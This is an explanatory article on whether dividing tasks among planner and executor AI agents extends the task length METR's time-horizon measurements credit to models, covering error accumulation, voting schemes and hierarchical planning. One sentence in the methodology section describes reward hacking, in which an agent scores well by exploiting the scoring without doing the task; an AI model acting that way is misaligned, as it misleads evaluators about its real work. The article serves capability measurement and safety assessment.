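# Does hierarchical agent orchestration extend the length of tasks AI systems can complete?

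## What task length means and how METR measures it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Researchers often describe an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, meaning the time a skilled human would need for the same work. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and mostly describe one model working alone in one loop.

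Developers can also put many agents on one task, some dividing up the work and others doing it. If this lets the same model finish longer tasks, single-agent measurements understate what existing models can do, and forecasts and safety judgments based on those measurements are inaccurate too.

Forecasts and safety assessments rely on METR's measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, extrapolated the trend to tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Cotra (2026) used METR's numbers to forecast progress in software engineering, with a median guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but decided within two months that this was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors and AI researchers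 both study METR's chart closely. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond its predecessors, partly because it estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes. If a user could get the same model to complete tasks several times longer by running it as a team, that estimate would be the wrong basis for judging its risk.

### One project, two arrangements

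Suppose a cinema wants a program that reads its ticket sales from old spreadsheets, works out the attendance for each film and shows the results on a web page. A competent programmer might need a day to write it.

In the simplest arrangement, one agent does the whole job. The model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The agent opens the spreadsheets, writes code to read them, finds that the dates come in two formats, fixes that, and moves on to the attendance figures and the web page. Every instruction, file and error message takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). On a long job the window fills up, and the scaffold has to replace the full history with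 a shorter version, usually the agent's own summary. This is called compaction.

The other arrangement gives the project to several agents. Orchestration means dividing one task among them and coordinating their work. A planning agent reads the cinema's request and splits it into reading the spreadsheets, computing attendance and building the page. It then starts a subagent for each part. A subagent is an agent that another agent launches for one subtask, usually with an empty context window. The subagents put their code in a common repository and report back to the planner, which checks whether the parts fit together and assigns repairs. This structure is called a planner-executor hierarchy, and on a bigger project it could have several levels, with planners working under planners. The repository serves as shared memory, a term that also covers task lists, notes and message boards that several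 agents read and write.

Subagents are appealing because each starts with a fresh context window and a small task. But the subagent building the web page has never had the spreadsheets in its context. If some films ran under two titles and the planner didn't pass that on, the page will list them twice, and the subagent can't detect the mistake. The lone agent did have the spreadsheets in its context at some point, although compaction may since have removed the detail.

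### From human hours to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length at which an agent running that model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR estimates the time horizon by timing people, running agents on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results.

Kwa and colleagues' original suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. Another 66 were single steps that take seconds. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, which requires working out the conversion rules from examples,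 takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

METR measures human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. In a METR note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead would raise the averages by about 25%, and that counting failed attempts as evidence of difficulty would also increase the measured lengths. The original paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

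METR then puts the model into a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small practice set and runs the agent on the full suite. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six independent runs per task (the 2025 paper used eight), each with limits on tokens and time. METR scores every run as a success or a failure, using a pass mark based on human performance where a task has a continuous score. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring without doing the task. Most models ran in METR's own "modular-public" scaffold, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, but METR's *Notes* for February 2026 show that it has since also taken measurements with the commercial coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex.

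The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success *p* for a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(*b*). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the average slope on its suite at roughly 0.6, so a task twice as long had about 1.8 times the odds of failure.

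If a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, its 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' measurements, in which 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model with a 4-hour horizon would complete an 8-hour task about 35% of the time, because the task is one doubling beyond the horizon and *p* is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)). If some improvement doubled the horizon to 8 hours, success on the same task would rise to 50%, or about 15 more successes in every hundred attempts. Detecting this difference on 8-hour tasks alone, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would require around 170 independent attempts for each arrangement, which is expensive when every attempt is a day's work for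 a human.

The slope of the fitted curve differs between models, so a model's 50% horizon is not always a good guide to its 80% horizon. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite. The first is nearly eleven times the second, which implies a slope of about 0.4. Kwa warns against reading too much into the second figure, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately, and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Orchestration could have the same effect. A hierarchy that helped only on long tasks would flatten the curve, and the fit could show a higher 50% horizon but a lower 80% horizon.

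An agent with a 50% success rate at a given task length can be much more likely to succeed at some tasks of that length than at others. In METR's example, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of the agent and keeping the best attempt would help with the mixed group, but would probably do little for the tasks on which every run had failed.

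### Working time, running time and the number of agents

METR's "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, using human working time as the unit. Kwa describes it as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. METR says it does not measure how long an AI can work by itself, although the phrase suggests this to many people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an 8-hour task in a few hours. Another might run for three days and produce something that a programmer could have written in an afternoon.

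The number of agents is a separate quantity again. Twenty agents running for five hours make a hundred agent-hours, and that total says how much computation somebody paid for. It leaves open whether the result would have taken a person a hundred hours or two. (The human figure is also one person's working time, which differs from the time a team would take.)

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. This requirement matters a great deal for any comparison with groups of agents. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few scattered facts doesn't qualify as a long task either, because the search can also be split up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that only make sense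 to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Without this rule, the question about orchestration would have an uninteresting answer, because a thousand agents can finish a thousand separate problems in the time one agent needs for one. But the rule applies only to work that splits "trivially", so orchestration could still produce a real gain. The cinema's program splits into three parts only after someone has decided what the spreadsheet reader passes to the attendance calculation and in what format. Most large software projects are like this. Proponents of planner-executor hierarchies claim that a planning agent can make those decisions well enough for the parts to fit together.

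A task's measured length depends on how well the person being timed knows the project. METR compares its testers to a new hire or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, an "8-hour task" could take someone who knows the code about half an hour to an hour and a half. Anyone claiming that a group of agents did weeks of human work therefore needs to specify whether those weeks are for someone who knows the project or someone new to it.

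### Current values and the top of the scale

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, calling the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the Mythos Preview horizon as "at least 16 hours". The table shows 50% horizons with their 95% confidence intervals. The values for the first five models predate March 2026, when METR found and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

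| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
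| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Metavert |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, appeared on November 20, 2026. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week (about 40 hours), and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is rounded and secondhand, and given the intervals in the table, it would be unwise to treat it as accurate to better than a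 factor of two.

The intervals widen toward the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the method needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only 5 tasks reach 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The longer tasks in the November update should raise that limit, but if their human times are also mostly estimates, much of the uncertainty will remain.

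The uncertainty in these estimates makes it hard to measure what orchestration adds. If a single agent has a horizon of about 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, a hierarchy that doubled the horizon would still fall inside that interval. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual values, because the same tasks are hard for different models. That should also hold for two arrangements of one model, but only if both attempt the same tasks. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

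METR's task suite has more room to measure models at higher success rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview, arguing that 50% is a low bar and that the suite is far from exhausted at 80%. He is right about the second point. The model's 80% horizon was around 4 hours, according to a chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the suite has more tasks on either side of that length. An orchestration experiment that looked at 80% success would use the better-measured part of the scale, but it would need to fit that part of the curve directly to avoid the problem Kwa describes.

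### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. In METR's comparison of domains, models' horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. Within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the situation changes during the work. For the November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgment, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

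OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check against real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Putting the middle of each band into METR's formula gives a slope of about 0.46, a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. These estimates are weak because they rest on only two data points, and the 80% horizon lies far below both bands. But Naam used the longer series, corrected upward for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and also got 16 minutes for OpenAI. He got nine minutes from similar Google data. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer than these, respectively.

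Some of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if OpenAI's estimates are for people who know the work, this difference would explain much of the gap, though not all of it. Messier tasks are a plausible reason for the rest. Either way, hours on METR's suite aren't directly comparable to hours of work inside a company, so a long project by a group of agents doesn't show an advantage over a single agent merely because its estimated human time exceeds METR's horizon for the same model.

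*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of how realistic METR's tasks are, quotes METR's acknowledgment that none of them involve interacting with other autonomous agents and that coordination would probably make them harder. A hierarchy adds this coordination work to tasks that a lone agent could simply start. Kwa makes a related point about very long horizons. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human. He says that with the present tasks there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

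## How errors add up over a long task and what dividing it changes

METR's curve shows how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that an agent can make a fatal mistake at any step, and longer tasks have more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the agent completes all *n* steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it gets through 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

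With length in time instead of steps, the formula becomes

success = 2^(−T/h)

where *T* is the length of the task and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Radioactive decay follows the same law, and *h* is the half-life. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a half-life of 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the general rule that the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps, but it raises the half-life from 69 steps to 693.

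### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to METR's data. He measures *T* in human working time, so an agent's half-life is the same as its 50% time horizon. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

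Ord drew the decay curve over METR's results for six agents. Overall it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, although he ran no formal comparison. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that, across models, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. Success seems to fall more gradually with length than a constant failure rate implies, and the difference is large for long tasks. An agent with a 4-hour horizon should complete a 16-hour task 6% of the time under Ord's model, but about 23% of the time under METR's curve with its average slope.

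Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. If he is right, an arrangement that catches mistakes early should let agents complete longer tasks.

### Ten parts of ten steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, working alone and without checks, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a planner splits the task into ten parts of ten steps and gives each part to a subagent running the same model, each subagent finishes its part 90.4% of the time. All ten finish 0.904^10 of the time, which is again 37%. Division alone doesn't change the success rate, because the same 100 steps still have to go right.

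If a check after each part detects every failure and a failed part gets one more attempt, a part fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.9% of the time. All ten parts then succeed 91% of the time. This adds little work, since on average only one part in ten needs a second attempt. If the check catches only 80% of failures, the success rate is 76%. A check that catches every failure but also rejects a tenth of the good parts lowers the success rate from 91% to 84%, because a bad second attempt sometimes replaces a good first one.

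These figures assume that the planner divided the task correctly. If it left something out or gave two subagents incompatible instructions, the whole can be wrong even if every part passes its check. If the planner divides the task correctly only 60% of the time, the 91% falls to 55%.

The last column of the table shows how long a task each arrangement could complete half the time.

| Arrangement | Success on 100 steps | 50% horizon |
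|---|---|---|
| One agent, no check | 37% | 69 steps |
| Ten parts, no check | 37% | 69 steps |
| One agent, perfect check at the end, one retry of the whole task | 60% | 122 steps |
| Ten-step parts, perfect check, one retry per part | 91% | about 755 steps |
| The same, but the check catches 80% of failures | 76% | about 260 steps |
| Perfect check, but the division is right 60% of the time | 55% | about 200 steps |

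With perfect checks on small parts, the horizon rises elevenfold. Small parts help because a mistake means repeating ten steps instead of a hundred. If the checks miss a fifth of the failures, the horizon rises less than fourfold. An unreliable planner does more harm than the middle column shows, because if it divides the task correctly less than half the time, the group cannot reach a 50% success rate at any task length.

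The same arithmetic applies to a single agent. A lone agent that tests its work after every ten steps and redoes a failed stretch also succeeds 91% of the time. Coding agents already do something like this when they run tests as they go. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found newer models much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. A group therefore needs some other advantage over a lone agent with the same checks. Fresh contexts could be one, if agents become more error-prone the longer they work.

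### Whether errors become more or less likely

Ord came to believe the opposite. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he withdrew the constant failure rate after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(T/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and *k* determines whether the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6. The figure for humans was 0.37, so human success falls even more slowly on very long tasks.

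A falling failure rate would be a reason not to divide a task. *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each fresh agent would start again at the high early rate, so splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry. With *k* at 0.6, ten fresh agents without checks would succeed only 8% of the time at a task that one agent completes 37% of the time. With *k* at 1.5, they would succeed 73% of the time.

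But METR's curve is weak evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, because it compares different tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its failure rate never changes within a task. At a length of 8 hours, it completes almost none of the first kind and 71% of the second, or 36% overall. At 16 hours, it completes 25% overall, whereas it would complete 13% if all tasks had the same constant failure rate that gave 36% at 8 hours. The failure rate appears to fall because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind of task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

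Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint, that no logistic or Weibull curve of this kind can rule out a rising failure rate, however precisely it is measured. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a 4-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an 8-hour task. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the two runs should both succeed less often than the one long run, because each has to get through the risky beginning. This comparison closely resembles the choice between two fresh agents and one agent that works straight through.

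In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the two runs did clearly worse. The two runs did better for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, which points to a failure rate that rises during a task. The newer release gave the same result for nine of ten strong models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured. Zhao also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks are no more varied in difficulty than short ones. The result could instead mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

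### An agent's own mistakes as a cause of more

Sinha and colleagues had already run a simple experiment of this kind. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

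The researchers tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each addition against the model's own previous total, right or wrong, so earlier mistakes carried into the total don't explain this decline.

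To test whether the decline came from the growing context or from the mistakes in it, the researchers rewrote the models' histories. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect. But the more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in these large models. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Deleting the earlier history reduced the problem, while telling the models to verify their answers did not fully solve it.

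The strongest theoretical case for fresh contexts is that a subagent starting with an empty context has no earlier mistakes to imitate. Dividing a task can help even without checks if accuracy falls during a run, whatever the cause. If a lone agent's accuracy per step drops from 99% to 98% halfway through a 100-step task, it completes the task 22% of the time. Ten fresh agents that split the steps evenly and stay at 99% complete it 37% of the time.

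However, self-conditioning can't explain such a drop when any mistake makes the task fail, because the task has already failed by the time there is a mistake to imitate. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could still find and repair the mistake, as in most software projects. A fresh context also doesn't fix mistakes in the work itself. For example, a subagent that receives a wrong total will add to it correctly and pass on another wrong total.

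Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, weaken the case further. The thinking versions of Qwen3 showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results makes a model less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn independently. Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, managed no more than six.

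Most current agents use thinking models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for the models that showed it most clearly. But Sinha and colleagues also report it in agents on more realistic tests, including online shopping, and adding up numbers is very different from maintaining a large program. For current agents, the case for fresh contexts probably depends more on the other ways a long context affects a model.

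### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system called MAKER, which divides a task as finely as possible. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that failures on a variant of the puzzle fitted an accumulation of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Small random errors are the easiest kind to remove by repetition.

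MAKER assigns every move to a separate agent. The agent receives the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER puts the same question to the model several times and accepts the first answer that leads every other answer by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

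1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

In the 100-step example, requiring a lead of two votes raises accuracy from 99% to 99.99% per step and from 37% to 99% for the whole task, and takes slightly more than two calls per step. Voting needs no separate test of whether a move is right, because random mistakes rarely win a vote.

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). The cost stays this low only if each agent's part is small. If each agent made *m* moves and MAKER compared whole sequences, fewer sequences would match and the cost would rise by a factor of 1/p^(m−1), where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, that factor is about 2.7 for 100 moves per agent and more than 20,000 for 1,000.

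MAKER made every move of the full puzzle correctly. Meyerson and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and accepted an answer only when it led by three votes. This took at least three million calls, but they estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. MAKER also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning.

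A programmer could write a short program that solves MAKER's million-move puzzle in minutes, as the researchers acknowledge, so the puzzle is far from a long task in METR's sense. MAKER also had no planner. People supplied the strategy, decided what counted as a step and specified exactly what each agent needed to know. MAKER supports the claim that a group of agents can carry out a known procedure with almost no errors, but people had already done most of what a planner-executor hierarchy would have to do on a software project.

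### Unknown steps and shared mistakes

Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real work has irregular boundaries between steps, which someone has to find, and that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. They are right that MAKER leaves open how to find those boundaries, though they too tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi.

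In an early test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split a calculation into two simpler ones and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication can be split in well-known ways, and the parts always combine by fixed rules.

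Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. Suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Requiring a lead of three votes then selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse. Even MAKER's run showed signs of shared mistakes. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

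Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which repeated attempts fail because they share the same mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of *n* pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As with MAKER, the models received the strategy in advance. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred on at most 8% of attempts at any step. In Checkers Jumping it almost never failed on most steps, but on a few it failed more than half the time, usually with the same wrong answer. When each agent used o4-mini to handle a single step, the agents failed beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, and voting could not correct the errors on the hard steps.

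To fix this, LEAD had the model work out eight moves ahead when votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice that a wrong move led to a contradiction. With this change, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces a side (195 moves). GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it worked through several steps per call instead of one. Dividing a task into very small parts can therefore remove the context an agent needs to notice its own mistake. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models got stuck on different steps, so a group that mixes models might catch errors that copies of one model would share.

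### Conditions for a gain

The 91% in the worked example depends on being able to redo one part without affecting the others. In the cinema project from the first section, a subagent might fix the spreadsheet reader by changing its date format and break the finished attendance code. The product formula is also unreliable when parts depend on each other. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes this for a tax system in which agents classify a transaction and then determine the jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. A wrong classification can make all the later steps wrong. If five steps are each right 90% of the time, all five are right 59% of the time if errors are independent, 90% if they all fall on the same difficult cases, and 50% if they never coincide.

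Agents also have to recognise a failed part before others build on it. *DIANOIA* (2026) distinguishes tasks by how well such failures can be detected. Tests can fully verify some programs, checks on mathematical answers are usually partial, and many open-ended tasks have no outside check. Without one, a group has to rely on agreement between agents, which stops helping once they share the same mistakes.

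The division has to be correct, and the subagents have to understand it. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 records of multi-agent runs that about one in sixteen instructions between agents leads to work that misses the target. If the planner in the worked example sent ten such instructions and no check caught the misunderstandings, all ten would be on target 53% of the time, and the overall success rate would fall from 91% to 49%. The paper treats the one-in-sixteen estimate as an upper bound on the loss, because runs that go wrong contain more instructions and a misunderstood one usually isn't a total loss. The estimate also rests largely on one multi-agent framework.

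How often the group must divide the task correctly to beat a lone agent depends on how the lone agent checks its work. With perfect checks, the group must divide the task correctly more than 40% of the time to beat a lone agent without checks, and more than 66% of the time to beat one that can retry the whole task once after a perfect check. If the lone agent checks itself every ten steps, the group can only match it, even with a flawless division, unless fresh contexts or more independent checks give the group's members a lower error rate.

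The longer the task, the less often the division has to be right for dividing to help. On 500 steps, a lone agent with one retry of the whole task succeeds 1.3% of the time, while fifty checked parts succeed 63% of the time if the division is right, so a division that was right only 3% of the time would still do better. But this comparison assumes the planner is equally accurate at any task length, and a planner that can split a day's work correctly may not be able to do the same for a month's.

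## How planners divide work, and how plans drift

In the previous section's calculations, the planner divided the task once, at the start, and the division was either right or wrong. Real systems can correct the division as results come in, so the length of task they can finish depends partly on what the planner learns during the work and whether it changes the plan in time.

### One cycle of planning and execution

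In a planner-executor hierarchy, the planner splits a task into subtasks and notes which ones need the results of others. It starts subagents only on the subtasks that can begin, giving each subagent instructions and a selected part of the context. After each round of reports, the planner adds, changes or drops subtasks and starts another round, or decides that the work is finished and stops.

Each handover loses information. In the cinema example, the planner might fail to tell a subagent that some films ran under two titles. Reports back to the planner lose information too. The subagent that reads the spreadsheets may notice that refunds appear as negative sales, judge this irrelevant to its subtask and report only that its code works. Its failed attempts and doubts are lost with its context. The planner then plans the next round from that report. With several levels of planners, each level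 shortens the reports it receives from the level below.

Passing everything on would fill the subagents' context windows with material they mostly don't need. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They report a success rate of 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant history, 86% when subagents got only an instruction and 84% when they got the full history. These averages don't match the paper's scores by difficulty level, which correspond to 46, 42 and 42 correct answers, or 92%, 84% and 84%. Selecting the history still gives the best result on those scores, but by only four questions.

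### HTN-Orchestrate, step by step

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that makes every step of the cycle explicit. "HTN" stands for hierarchical task network, an older idea from automated planning in which a tree shows how each task breaks down into smaller ones. One planner maintains the tree, and each task at the bottom gets its own local orchestrator, which manages the workers that search, calculate and check.

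The tree starts with only the original question. Parent-child links record how a task divides, and sibling links record which task needs another's result. A task is ready when it has no children, hasn't started and depends on no unfinished sibling. For each ready task, the planner receives the original question, the task itself, the tasks above it and summaries of the results it depends on. The planner then either sends the task to a local orchestrator or splits it into at most four children. The system checks that the children cover the whole parent task and that their dependencies aren't circular.

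The planner can thus wait for results before deciding how to split the tasks that depend on them. One question in the experiments was when a radio station began broadcasting. The clues lead from a 1993 role-playing-game supplement to one of its authors, his children's book and his father's radio program. HTN-Orchestrate first found the supplement's four authors, then wrote a subtask to check which of them had published a children's book in 2015. A version that planned everything in advance had to write its subtasks without the names, so it searched separately for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games and compared the two lists afterward. Both versions gave the right answer, but planning in advance took 20 workers instead of 15.

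A local orchestrator receives the original question, its own objective, the tasks above it and the summaries of earlier results. Each summary can have at most 6,000 characters, and all of them together at most 24,000. As workers report back, the orchestrator chooses one of three actions:

- It dispatches workers if the reports don't yet give a complete answer that it can verify. Up to three workers can run at once, either to research something new or to recheck a proposed answer.
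- It waits if the reports are insufficient but a worker is still running and there is no other gap to investigate.
- It finishes if a worker has confirmed a complete answer, or if no promising line of research remains.

After at most twelve such decisions, the orchestrator combines the reports into a summary with references to the evidence and marks the task as resolved or unresolved. A parent task gets its result only after all its children have returned theirs, and summaries move up the tree to the original question. Tasks that depend on an unresolved task still start, using whatever partial findings it produced. This keeps the work moving, but later subtasks may build on a weak result.

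If the first tree doesn't yield an answer, the planner may build one more. It keeps only the facts from the first tree that are backed by a verbatim quotation and a source. In one case, the workers couldn't find a blog post with a list of 24 songs. The planner kept the candidate albums and the posts the workers had ruled out, added a search for the blog's weekly feature, and found the list. Without the second tree, the system named the wrong song.

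### What the tree adds

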